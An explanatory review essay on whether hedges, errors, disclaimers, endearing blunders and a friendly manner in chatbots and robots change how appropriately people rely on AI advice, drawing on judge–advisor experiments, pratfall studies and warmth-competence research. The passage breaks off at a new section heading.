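# Whether visible AI fallibility raises or lowers appropriate user reliance

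## What appropriate reliance means and how it is measured

A person who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The chatbot begins its answer with "I'm not sure, but". The person can act on the answer, look it up elsewhere, ring a pharmacist or ignore it. The expression of doubt may prevent some harm if the answer is wrong, but it may discourage the person from following good advice if it is right.

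Chatbots of this kind run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to reply in ordinary language. Their mistakes often read as fluently as their correct answers. Researchers define appropriate reliance as accepting such a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges help people do this in almost exactly this situation, with 404 participants and answers to medical questions that expressed uncertainty in different ways.

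Displayed fallibility is any sign a user can see that a system is or may be wrong. A hedge marks a particular answer as uncertain, usually in words, though some interfaces use a percentage or coloured highlighting instead. An error counts as displayed fallibility once the user notices it, for instance a wrong date or a sum that does not add up. A correction is a later message that replaces an earlier answer. An apology expresses regret for a mistake, with or without a better answer. A standing disclaimer is a fixed warning that the system can make mistakes, shown regardless of the answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, call such warnings ubiquitous across the major chatbot platforms.

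### Liking, trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Studies of displayed fallibility measure at least four different things, and it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about another. Liking is how much a person enjoys using a system or warms to it. Trust is an attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice. Appropriate reliance also depends on whether that advice was right.

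The hedge in the ibuprofen case could raise some of these and lower others. The person might like the modest tone but rate the chatbot less trustworthy, and still take the ibuprofen when they shouldn't.

User satisfaction is a poor guide to appropriate reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people handle false statements from AI advisers. In one experiment, participants choosing a car were more satisfied with a search tool built on a language model even when their decisions were less accurate, so a developer who tracked only satisfaction would have counted the tool as a success.

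Trust predicts behaviour better, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' stated willingness to rely on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations, and found a correlation of 0.425, so the questionnaire answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In an experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who had received feedback on an unhelpful assistant rated its reliability at 2.5 on a 7-point scale, but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Ratings and behaviour mostly moved together in that paper's experiments. Where they differed, the ratings were generally more sensitive to how good the assistant was, which suggests that people can recognise that an adviser is poor without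 acting on it.

People can rely on advice without trusting its source. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who does not trust an adviser but still sees the adviser's recommendation as the best option available. Time pressure or a lack of confidence in one's own judgement can also lead people to rely on advice they do not trust.

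### The reliance table

The common definition of appropriate reliance comes from crossing two facts: whether the advice is right, and whether the user accepts it.

| | User accepts the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this definition but notes that the literature has not settled on one. A serious objection is that the definition can count sensible behavior as over-reliance. Suppose an AI system is right 95 times in 100 and its answers give no sign of which five are wrong. A user who accepts all 100 has behaved sensibly, but the definition counts five instances of over-reliance.

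Many teams of a person and an AI do worse than the AI would alone, which suggests that people rely on it too little. Yet case-by-case analysis of the same experiments shows that most of the lost accuracy comes from people accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) resolves this contradiction by splitting the loss in two. One part comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, compared with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. The other comes from following it on the wrong occasions. The paper uses "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" only for the overall level. Most experimenters keep the case-by-case meaning in the table, which is easier to count, but the split is useful here because displayed fallibility could affect either part.

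### The judge–advisor experiment

To measure how advice affects someone, a researcher needs to know what that person would have said without it. In a judge–advisor experiment, the participant, called the judge, therefore makes one estimate before receiving advice and another afterward.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used the method with 202 people who guessed someone's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound short of the truth. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people in an earlier study. The usual measure of how far such advice moves a person is the weight of advice:

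weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, give an example in which a judge first estimates 150 pounds, is advised 163 and settles on 155. The judge has moved 5 of the 13 pounds towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 5/13, or about 0.38. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. The measure is undefined if the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. According to Logg and colleagues, people in earlier research moved on average only 30% to 35% of the way towards advice, although they would generally do better to go halfway when they have a single randomly chosen adviser.

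A group mean of 0.3 can mislead because it might come from ten people who each moved three-tenths of the way toward the advice, or from seven who ignored it and three who adopted it completely. Himmelstein and Budescu model declining, adopting and compromising as separate responses for this reason. More important here, the formula does not include the correct answer. If the person in the photograph had weighed 140 pounds, the judge who moved from 150 to 155 would still score 0.38, despite moving further from the true weight. Weight of advice measures reliance, and a researcher has to compare it across good and bad advice to judge whether that reliance was appropriate.

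### Measures for yes-or-no tasks

Many experiments ask questions with two possible answers, such as whether a hotel review is genuine or whether a drug treats a condition. The simplest measure of reliance in these experiments is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the AI's. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains that this measure is weak because it does not distinguish people who followed the advice from people who already held the same view.

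Agreement rates can greatly overstate reliance. Suppose a person working alone answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will both be right on 56% of questions and both wrong on 6%, so they will agree 62% of the time before the person sees any advice. A more knowledgeable person would agree with the AI even more often, and measuring reliance by agreement would count that knowledge as reliance.

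One remedy is to count only the questions on which the person and the AI disagreed at first. The switch fraction is the share of those on which the person went over to the AI's answer. This removes the coincidental agreement, but it treats a switch to a right answer and a switch to a wrong one as the same event. Schemmer and colleagues separate them with two rates:

- Switching to right advice: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person changed to the right answer. They call this relative AI reliance.
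- Holding out against wrong advice: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer. They call this relative self-reliance.

A perfect user would score 100% on both switching and holding out. Someone who never changes an answer scores 0% on switching and 100% on holding out, and someone who always adopts the AI's answer scores the reverse, so neither rate is very informative alone.

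Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 participants, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and held out against wrong advice 71.9% of the time. They therefore gave way to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost exactly as often as they switched to right advice. This fits a general reluctance to change their answers, with little sign that they could tell good advice from bad, better than it fits Schemmer and colleagues' interpretation, which took the high figure for holding out as a sign that people could recognise bad advice.

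Another group saw the same verdicts with the influential words in each review highlighted. They switched to right advice more often (38.9%) and held out against wrong advice slightly less often (69.5%), though the second difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence of more selective reliance, but the gain in switching was only borderline significant. Average trust scores barely differed between the groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the effect.

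Both rates require a first answer, but people who consult a chatbot seldom write one down beforehand. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) add in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that committing to a first answer may itself anchor the final decision. Without a first answer, researchers can compare people who received advice with a separate group who did not, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does for some of its data. This comparison shows how far the advice moved people on average, but not which individuals changed their minds.

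### Less reliance and better reliance

In a hypothetical example, an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Three people use it, and each time one of them rejects an answer, they have a 60% chance of finding the right one on their own.

User A accepts everything and ends with 80 right answers. User B is put off by a warning and accepts half the answers at random. That half contains 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones. B works out the other 50 alone and gets 30 right, for a total of 70. User C sees signs of doubt on some answers and pays attention to which ones. C accepts 76 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones, then works out the remaining 18 and gets about 11 right, for a total of about 87.

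| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Answers rejected | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| B, accepts half at random | 40 | 10 | 50 | 70 |
| C, accepts selectively | 76 | 6 | 18 | about 87 |

B and C both rely on the system less than A does, but only C relies on it more appropriately. A study that measured only over-reliance would count both as improvements, since B accepts half as many wrong answers as A. It would miss the 40 right answers that B rejects. Published research runs this risk. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance and found that 13 reported over-reliance but only 8 reported under-reliance.

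A user who accepted 82 answers at random, the same number as C, would end with about 76 right. C gets ten or so more, entirely from knowing which answers to doubt. The split proposed by Guo and colleagues gives a similar picture when applied loosely to this example. A user who could spot every error would accept the 80 right answers, reject the 20 wrong ones and finish with 92. A falls 12 short of that, all from accepting too much. B falls 22 short, with 12 from accepting too little and 10 from choosing badly which answers to reject. C falls about 5 short, with 4 from imperfect choices.

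Random doubt lowers B's score because the system is more accurate than B. If the system got only 50 of the 100 questions right, accepting everything would yield 50 and accepting half at random would yield 55. A blanket warning can therefore help people whose own judgement is better than the system's, even if they get no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Once the system improves enough to outperform them, the same warning starts to lower their accuracy.

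Final accuracy cannot settle the matter either. Schoeffer and colleagues describe two hypothetical aids to decision-making, both of which raise accuracy from 50% to 60% with an AI that is right 70% of the time. One cuts the share of advice that people accept from 50% to 30%, and every answer they still accept is right. The other raises acceptance to 90%, and every answer they reject is one they should have kept. The totals match, but only the people with the first aid have learned to tell good advice from bad. (Their tasks are yes-or-no, so rejecting a wrong answer automatically gives the right one. With a medical question there are usually many other ways to be wrong, hence the 60% in the example above.)

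The test for any display of fallibility is whether it shifts reliance overall or makes it more selective. An overall shift changes people's acceptance of right and wrong answers by about the same amount, while more selective reliance widens the gap between them. Someone who accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones is relying selectively, whereas someone who accepts 50% of both is not. To apply the test, researchers have to report both acceptance rates. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does so for explanations attached to AI advice. Adding explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on following advice did not measurably depend on whether the advice was right. The paper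 cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

### Reliance in conversation

These measures come from experiments with a single piece of advice and a known answer. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that they are harder to apply to conversations with a language model. A user may object or rephrase the question several times, so there is no single moment when they accept the advice. They may also use one claim from a reply and drop another, or accept the reasoning but reject the conclusion. Questions about careers or relationships may have no right answer to score against. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording more of what people do, such as whether they open the cited sources and how much of the model's text they keep in their own writing.

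Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, took this approach with 77 participants. They planted plausible errors in a chatbot's replies and logged participants' clicks, scrolling and copying as they worked on a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. Participants whose finished work contained more of the planted errors tended to skip careful reading at the start and paste in whole sections. Some of them hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question but still accepted the error. The logs show which habits go with over-reliance, but not whether those habits cause it.

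Checking deserves separate measurement because someone who rings the pharmacist before taking the ibuprofen has much better grounds for accepting the chatbot's answer than someone who doesn't check. Villavicencio and colleagues measured both checking and agreement while 192 people answered eight medical questions with help from a chatbot that got four of them wrong. Highlighting uncertain words made participants agree with the chatbot more. Attaching an uncertainty score to each step of its reasoning barely changed agreement, but participants searched less and followed fewer links to check the answer, an effect that measuring agreement alone would have missed.

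## The pratfall effect: when a mistake makes someone more likeable

People sometimes like a person more after that person makes a mistake, which social psychologists call the pratfall effect. Researchers who study errors by robots and chatbots often cite it when they ask whether people might like an imperfect machine more. The original experiment supports the narrower claim that a clumsy accident makes someone more likeable when their ability is already well established.

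### The spilled coffee

In *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness*, Aronson, Willerman and Floyd (1966) played tape recordings to 48 male students at the University of Minnesota. Each student heard an actor playing a contestant for *College Bowl*, a quiz for university teams. On some tapes the contestant got 92% of the difficult questions right and then described his many successes at school, academic and otherwise. On others he got 30% right and described average grades and few other achievements. Half of the tapes ended there, and on the other half the contestant spilled a cup of coffee and apologised. There were therefore four versions, each heard by about twelve students if they were evenly divided.

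The students then rated how appealing they found the man. The spill raised the ratings of the contestant who had got nearly everything right and lowered those of the mediocre one. Aronson and colleagues had predicted both results. They reasoned that a superior person can seem superhuman and therefore distant, and that a blunder makes him seem less so. A mediocre person doesn't seem distant in the first place, so the blunder only counts against him.

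Spilling coffee gave the students no evidence about how much the contestant knew, and they had already heard his quiz score, so they had a measure of his competence before the accident. The experiment also measured only how much the students liked him. Nobody asked them whether they would rely on his answer to the next question, which is the closest equivalent to relying on a chatbot.

### Later experiments with people

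Follow-up studies found that the effect depended on the observer. Helmreich, Aronson and LeFan (1970), in *To err is humanizing sometimes*, compared observers with high, average and low self-esteem. The blunder made an able person more likeable only to observers with average self-esteem, and those with high self-esteem preferred an equally able person who had not blundered. Deaux (1972) found a stronger effect in men than in women, which matters because the 1966 sample contained no women.

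Mettee and Wilkins (1972) varied the size of the accident and measured respect separately from liking. In the minor version, listeners heard a cup spill and the man's anguished reaction. In the major version, the interviewer turned hostile and the man apologised profusely. The minor accident barely changed liking for an able man and slightly reduced respect for him. The major one raised liking significantly but did not raise respect. People deciding whether to act on advice presumably care more about whether they respect the adviser than whether they like him, so this is early evidence against inferring respect from liking.

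A later dissertation, Jones's *Competence and transcendence in interpersonal attraction* (1987), found nearly the opposite pattern from the original study. Jones distinguished peripheral blunders, which lie outside the skill on show, from central ones, which fall within it, and proposed that peripheral blunders were more likely to attract people. The experiment again used a quiz, but the accident was a mishap with a computer. Observers rated incompetent and merely competent contestants higher for liking, respect and admiration if they blundered. Superior contestants, the only ones for whom Aronson and colleagues had found a benefit, did not get higher ratings for blundering.

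Psychologists also disagree about why the effect occurs. One alternative to the humanising account is that observers compare themselves with the person who blundered, and an able rival's accident makes the comparison less painful. Another is that a blunder makes people pay closer attention, so they notice more of an able person's merits and more of a mediocre person's failings. If comparison drives the effect, it may not carry over to chatbots, since most people do not measure their own worth against one.

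### Robots that stumble

The best-known test with a machine predates chatbots built on language models. In *To err is robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) had 45 people, mostly university students, talk with NAO, a small humanoid robot that a researcher controlled from behind a bookshelf. The robot asked each participant ten questions and then gave ten instructions for building with LEGO bricks. It performed flawlessly for 24 participants and made eight errors with the other 21. The errors included falling silent for 15 seconds, cutting the participant off, repeating a sentence six times, getting stuck on the word "yellow", repeatedly failing to grasp an object, and telling the participant to throw three blocks on the floor.

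| Rating (1 to 5) | Faulty robot | Flawless robot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability | 4.30 | 3.93 | 0.044 |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.33 | 3.23 | 0.723 |
| Human-likeness | 1.97 | 2.33 | 0.109 |

Participants liked the faulty robot better and did not think it less intelligent. The evidence that they liked it better is thin, however. The p-value was 0.044, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05, and Mirnig and colleagues tested three ratings. The standard correction for three tests would lower the threshold to about 0.017, so the likeability result would no longer be significant.

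The human-likeness scores also don't fit the usual explanation, that blunders make a robot more likeable by making it seem more human. The faulty robot scored lower than the flawless one, though the difference was not statistically significant. The flawless robot also scored only slightly above the midpoint for intelligence, so participants hardly saw it as superhuman. Laughter was a typical reaction to the errors, and amusement may explain the extra liking better than the pratfall effect does.

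Mirnig and colleagues described the errors in their study as unrelated to the task. They contrasted them with those in an experiment by Ragni and colleagues (2016), in which a robot competed against people in reasoning and memory games and sometimes made mistakes in the games themselves. Ragni's participants enjoyed the interaction more when the robot erred, but they rated it less competent, less reliable and less intelligent, and performed worse themselves.

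Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed this literature and listed several studies in which people seemed to enjoy a robot's failures. They cautioned that the errors were not critical and that the tasks, such as building a LEGO bridge, had little personal relevance to participants.

More recent experiments have tended to measure trust instead of liking, and their results are less favourable to faulty robots. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve six picture puzzles with a robot arm that failed in three of them. It froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle in the wrong slot or moved off without gripping the piece. Failures reduced trust and perceived intelligence, and a mix of failures did more damage than the same one repeated, although robots that acknowledged their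 failures fared better. The freeze was as long as one of the pauses in the NAO experiment, but here it interrupted the robot's work.

### Obeying a faulty robot

Two experiments from the same period as the NAO study looked at what people did. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), 40 participants arrived at a house for lunch with a friend, who was out, and found the friend's robot there instead. For some participants the robot moved smoothly and did as they asked, while for the others it carried out a selection incorrectly and sometimes drove off in the wrong direction. The robot then made four odd requests: to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop and log in with a password the robot supplied.

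Participants rated the faulty robot significantly less reliable and less trustworthy, but they obeyed it about as often as the other robot. A university press release, Cision's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*, reported that almost 90% of participants followed the robot's instructions. Compliance was lower for the request to pour orange juice into a plant pot, which 27 of the 40 did. Salem and colleagues reported that people's willingness to comply depended on whether the effects of the request could be undone, which fits this result because the juice couldn't be recovered, while letters thrown in a bin could.

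The errors affected people's attitudes but had no detectable effect on their behaviour. The study could have detected only a large effect on behaviour. For example, if each group had 20 people and 18 obeyed the correct robot, the number obeying the faulty robot would have had to fall to 11 for the difference to be statistically significant on a standard test.

Participants' explanations suggest another reason for caution. A companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), reports that 26 of the 40 gave "autopilot" answers, meaning that they were just following instructions. Eight mentioned that they were taking part in an experiment, and some saw the robot as an extension of the researchers. People who obey because they assume that a university has everything under control are relying more on the university than on the robot, and the robot's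 bad driving gives them little evidence about whether that assumption is right.

The second experiment, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), raised the apparent stakes. A robot guided 26 people in an ordinary navigation task, and then the researchers staged a fire with artificial smoke and alarms. All 26 followed the robot, although half had watched it guide badly only minutes earlier. In further exploratory trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

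All 13 people followed the robot, but with so few participants, the true refusal rate could be as high as about one in five. By contrast, in the same group's earlier simulations, with more than 1,000 participants, most people would not follow a robot in a later emergency after it made a single mistake. CBS News reported that the researchers suggested people in the staged fire saw the robot as an authority figure and were more willing to trust it under stress.

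Neither experiment offers evidence that blunders raised reliance. Participants mostly obeyed the robot whether or not it had erred, so over-reliance persisted despite visible errors. The results can't rule out a small positive effect either, because nearly everyone complied with the flawless robot, leaving almost no room for a pratfall to increase compliance. They do show that people may keep following a robot even when they rate its trustworthiness low.

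### Blunders that repel

The spilled coffee may have been charming partly because it was harmless, but other socially awkward mistakes are not harmless. In *Off the Mark*, Mueller, Kuester and von Janda (2022) asked participants to imagine requesting a joke from a voice assistant in front of family and friends. The assistant told an inoffensive joke, an offensive joke about blondes or a racist joke, or it failed technically. In the milder technical failure, it gave up after three attempts at the command. In the more severe one, it did not respond. They ran the experiment twice, with 268 people and then 339.

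| What the assistant did | Mean liking, first experiment | Mean liking, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Told an inoffensive joke | 5.84 | 5.32 |
| Told a joke about blondes | 5.52 | 5.10 |
| Gave up after three attempts | 4.15 | 4.78 |
| Did not respond | 3.81 | 4.38 |
| Told a racist joke | 3.69 | 3.46 |

In both experiments, the assistant that told the inoffensive joke scored slightly higher than the one that told the blonde joke, though the differences were not statistically significant. Mueller and colleagues take the blonde joke's high scores as support for the pratfall effect, but that effect requires the blunderer to do better than someone who made no mistake. The results suggest that the minor offence lowered the assistant's scores little, if at all, and did not make it more likeable.

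The racist joke made the assistant less likeable than silence did. In the second experiment, it also lowered the intention to use the assistant again to 2.35 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3.52 after no response and 4.62 after the blonde joke. A developer who scripted social slips to seem relatable would be relying on every user to draw the line between mild and severe in the same place, but that line varies between cultures. Even *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025), which explores whether a robot might benefit from swearing after an accident, cites mainly U.S. evidence that people find cursing more funny than offensive.

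### From pratfalls to reliance

An argument that endearing mistakes make people rely on a chatbot more has to run roughly as follows:

1. Users see the chatbot as highly able.
2. The blunder has nothing to do with the task.
3. The blunder makes users like the chatbot more.
4. Users who like the chatbot more rely on it more.

In the 1966 experiment, listeners could be sure of the contestant's ability because the quiz had right answers and they heard his results. A person asking a chatbot about ibuprofen usually has no such score, so a mistake may be one of the few clues to the system's competence. Some users will take it as a sign that the system is mediocre, and in the experiment, spilling coffee made the mediocre contestant less likeable.

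The chatbot must also seem distant at first for a blunder to make it seem closer, and many chatbots already have a friendly, conversational manner. In *Artificial Normality*, Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) propose that when a conversational agent seems human, a minor error seems normal, so users are less inclined to look for its cause and less likely to react badly. Their two experiments generally supported this. Users stayed satisfied because they dismissed the error as normal, whereas in the pratfall effect the error makes the agent more likeable. This doesn't help appropriate reliance, because users who don't ask why an error happened learn little about when to expect the next one.

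#### Which errors are like spilled coffee?

Jones's division between peripheral and central blunders is useful for classifying a chatbot's errors. A clumsy joke, a misplaced emoji, a wrong name in a greeting or a typing error in small talk is peripheral, like the spilled coffee. An invented reference, a wrong dose or a sum that doesn't add up is central, like a wrong answer in the quiz. Many errors can be either, depending on what the user wants. A misspelt word is peripheral in an answer about headaches but central when the user has asked the chatbot to proofread a cover letter. A misspelt medicine name could be either, depending on whether it points to a different medicine.

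Chatbots also have fewer ways than people do to make a mistake that is peripheral to their main task. A quiz contestant can lose his grip on a cup without his memory failing. A chatbot does nearly everything in words, and the same model produces both the greeting and the dosage advice. If it repeats a sentence six times, as the NAO robot did, a user might reasonably wonder whether the same fault affected the advice. The user may be wrong in a particular case, but the pratfall effect depends on the mistake being irrelevant, and that is difficult to reproduce in text.

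#### Does the blunder raise liking, and does liking raise reliance?

Evidence that blunders increase liking is mixed, even when the blunder is harmless. Aronson and colleagues found this effect for superior people, while Jones found it for everyone else. Mirnig and colleagues found it in a small sample, with a borderline result. Mueller and colleagues found at best no loss of liking after a minor social slip, and a clear loss after technical failures.

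In the two joke experiments, people who liked the assistant more also tended to be more willing to use it again. The correlations were 0.83 and 0.61, so liking accounted for about 69% and 37% of the variation in intention to use it again. But people who liked the assistant also tended to rate it as competent, with the same two correlations, and either opinion could have driven the intention. Wanting to use a voice assistant again is also very different from accepting a particular answer. Someone may happily return to a chatbot for conversation and still check elsewhere what it says about medicines.

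Behavioural evidence is scarcer. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, and had them bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Some videos showed a failure followed by a success, and others showed only a success. If a mistake made people more willing to rely on the robot, they should have had more confidence in it after seeing it fail and recover than after seeing it only succeed. Instead, a success had the same effect on perceived reliability whether or not a failure came before it, so the earlier failure neither helped nor hurt. However, the robot failed at the task itself, so the study did not test the effect of an unrelated blunder such as spilling coffee.

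A second-hand report suggests that social attachment and trust may move in opposite directions. Criminal Law Library Blog's *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes* describes an experiment with a socially expressive robot. When the robot made mistakes, participants' oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, rose while their reported trust fell. Oxytocin's effects depend heavily on the social setting, so the rise is weak evidence that people felt closer to the robot.

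In one marketing study, a visible flaw increased purchases among distracted buyers. Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012), in *When blemishing leads to blossoming*, offered students a discounted chocolate bar and let some of them see that it was broken. Seeing the break made students approached just before an exam twice as likely to buy the bar, but made those approached while strolling half as likely to. If anything similar holds for chatbots, an endearing flaw would work best on the users paying least attention to the answer, who are also the least likely to catch a mistake in it.

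But if all four steps do hold for some chatbot and some harmless slip, users would accept more of its answers, right and wrong alike, because a slip unrelated to the task doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong. The effect would be the opposite of a blanket warning's. For the users in the earlier example, who get 60% right on their own, raising acceptance from 70% to 80% would increase the number of correct final answers per 100 questions from 74 to 76 if the chatbot gets 80 right, but reduce it from 53 to 52 if the chatbot gets only 50 right.

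## Warmth and competence: does a friendly manner make people believe more?

The stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy, Peter Glick and Jun Xu published in 2002, holds that people judge each other mainly on warmth and competence. Warmth is whether someone means to help or harm, which people infer from signs such as good nature and sincerity. Competence is whether the person is able to do what they intend, which people infer from intelligence and skill. The two judgements can differ, as when someone enjoys a friend's company but ignores the friend's medical opinions.

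Judgements of warmth and competence often diverge. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, asked online workers to rate chatbots that had been described to them in various ways. A chatbot "modeled after" a toddler seemed warm but not competent, and one modelled after a shrewd travel executive seemed competent but not warm.

Trust in an adviser can rest on ability, the belief that the adviser knows the answer, or on goodwill, the belief that the adviser will share it honestly. Suppose a friend knows the right answer to 60 out of 100 questions about medicines and always passes it on. A pharmacist knows 95 but recommends something more profitable in 10 of those cases, and so gives 85 right answers. Someone may reasonably like the friend more but believe the pharmacist. If the friend then gets a dose wrong, the friend's kindness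 is no reason to trust the next dose they suggest.

Friendliness is some evidence of a person's intentions, but it is weak evidence of goodwill in a chatbot, because a developer can produce it with a line of instructions. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, made a chatbot warmer partly by instructing it, "You are a warm, friendly assistant."

A chatbot's friendliness is separate from whether it shows that it can be wrong, but friendliness may change how people react to its mistakes. Yazan and colleagues cite Cao and colleagues (2024), who found that people forgave a chatbot's errors more readily when it seemed more human.

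### How much warmth adds to trust

Competence seems to matter far more than warmth when people rate how much they trust a language model. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) compared three levels of each. Trust was 2.31 points higher at the highest level of competence than at the lowest, while the same difference for warmth was 0.60 points. Nearly all of the warmth difference was between the lowest and middle levels, so extra friendliness added little trust once a model was moderately friendly.

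Warmth and competence also appeared to affect trust independently. Warmth added a small amount of trust whether competence was low or high, so it could offset only a small part of the trust a model lost by seeming incompetent. Trust rose by about half a point with cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels) but did not measurably change with affective empathy (sharing the feeling).

### Toddlers and trained professionals

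Khadpe and colleagues found a drawback to presenting a chatbot as highly competent, which developers might be expected to do if competence earns trust. They ran their experiments before chatbots built on large language models were in common use, and customer-service workers secretly played the chatbot. The workers answered participants' questions about flights and hotels from a fixed database, without knowing how the researchers had described the chatbot to each participant.

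In the main experiment, 140 people planned a holiday with this assistant. Some read beforehand that it was modelled after a toddler or an inexperienced teenager, and others read that it was modelled after a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. A control group read no description. In a separate experiment, 80 people each read one of the four descriptions and rated how willing they were to try the assistant, without using it.

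| Average rating (1 to 5) | Low-competence description | High-competence description |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to try it, without using it | 1.50 | 2.95 |
| Expected usability, before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it, after use | 4.25 | 3.42 |

The high-competence descriptions attracted people to the assistant, but after using it, people were more willing to continue if they had expected less. Khadpe and colleagues explain this with contrast theory, the idea that people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations. Warm descriptions made people more willing to try the assistant and cooperate with it. People given these descriptions also wrote more to it, an average of 101 words compared with 82, but were not measurably more willing to keep using it.

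The low-competence descriptions were false, so this result is only weak support for humble chatbots. An assistant that is described as a toddler but performs like a professional will always exceed expectations, and the experiment did not include an assistant as limited as its description. Understating competence by a smaller amount may not work either. In a further experiment with five descriptions, willingness to keep using the assistant was highest for the toddler (4.42) and lowest for the trained professional (3.35), but the four descriptions other than the toddler did not differ significantly from each other.

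Khadpe and colleagues suggest that a designer could attract users by presenting an assistant as competent, then lower their expectations with a message such as "I'm still learning how to best respond to questions like yours". This message would display fallibility in order to prevent disappointment. Because it would apply equally to every answer, it might make users happier with the assistant without helping them spot its mistakes.

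Later studies have looked more directly at acceptance and trust. Xiao and colleagues (2024), in work reviewed by Yazan and colleagues, found that people accepted chatbots more readily if they sounded competent. Warmth made chatbots seem less risky but did not increase acceptance. Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) found that people placed more trust in an extroverted financial adviser built on a language model, even though its guidance was worse. The 2020 result was about willingness to keep using an assistant, so it may still hold. But the later findings do not support the idea that people believe a chatbot more if it seems less able.

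### False health advice in a conversational style

Takayanagi and colleagues' result raises the possibility that a sociable manner increases belief in bad advice. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify*, a preregistered online experiment with 477 people. The researchers told participants that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant asked it one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

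Participants who received the more conversational version found the information more credible. Liao and Sundar argue that the conversational style increased trust by making people less likely to apply the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions.

If that explanation is right, the style removed a poor reason for doubt, since whether a machine can detect emotions has almost no bearing on whether ginger treats cancer. But the explanation is less certain than the effect. In an earlier conference abstract for the same experiment, Liao and Sundar attributed the higher trust to a stronger sense of social presence, roughly the feeling of dealing with a person.

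The experiment also tested four approaches to checking. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, similar to the standing disclaimers on commercial chatbots. A third group had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, and a fourth could click one if they wished. McVerry reports that nearly half of the fourth group clicked. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and the icon alone did not lower it.

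People who choose to check an answer are probably more doubtful to begin with, which may explain some of the difference between those who clicked and those who didn't. Requiring the click avoids this problem. A larger limitation is that every answer was false, so any fall in belief counted as an improvement. The experiment cannot show whether a conversational style also makes people believe true answers more, or whether the checking button would also have lowered their belief in true answers.

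### A warm chatbot alongside web search

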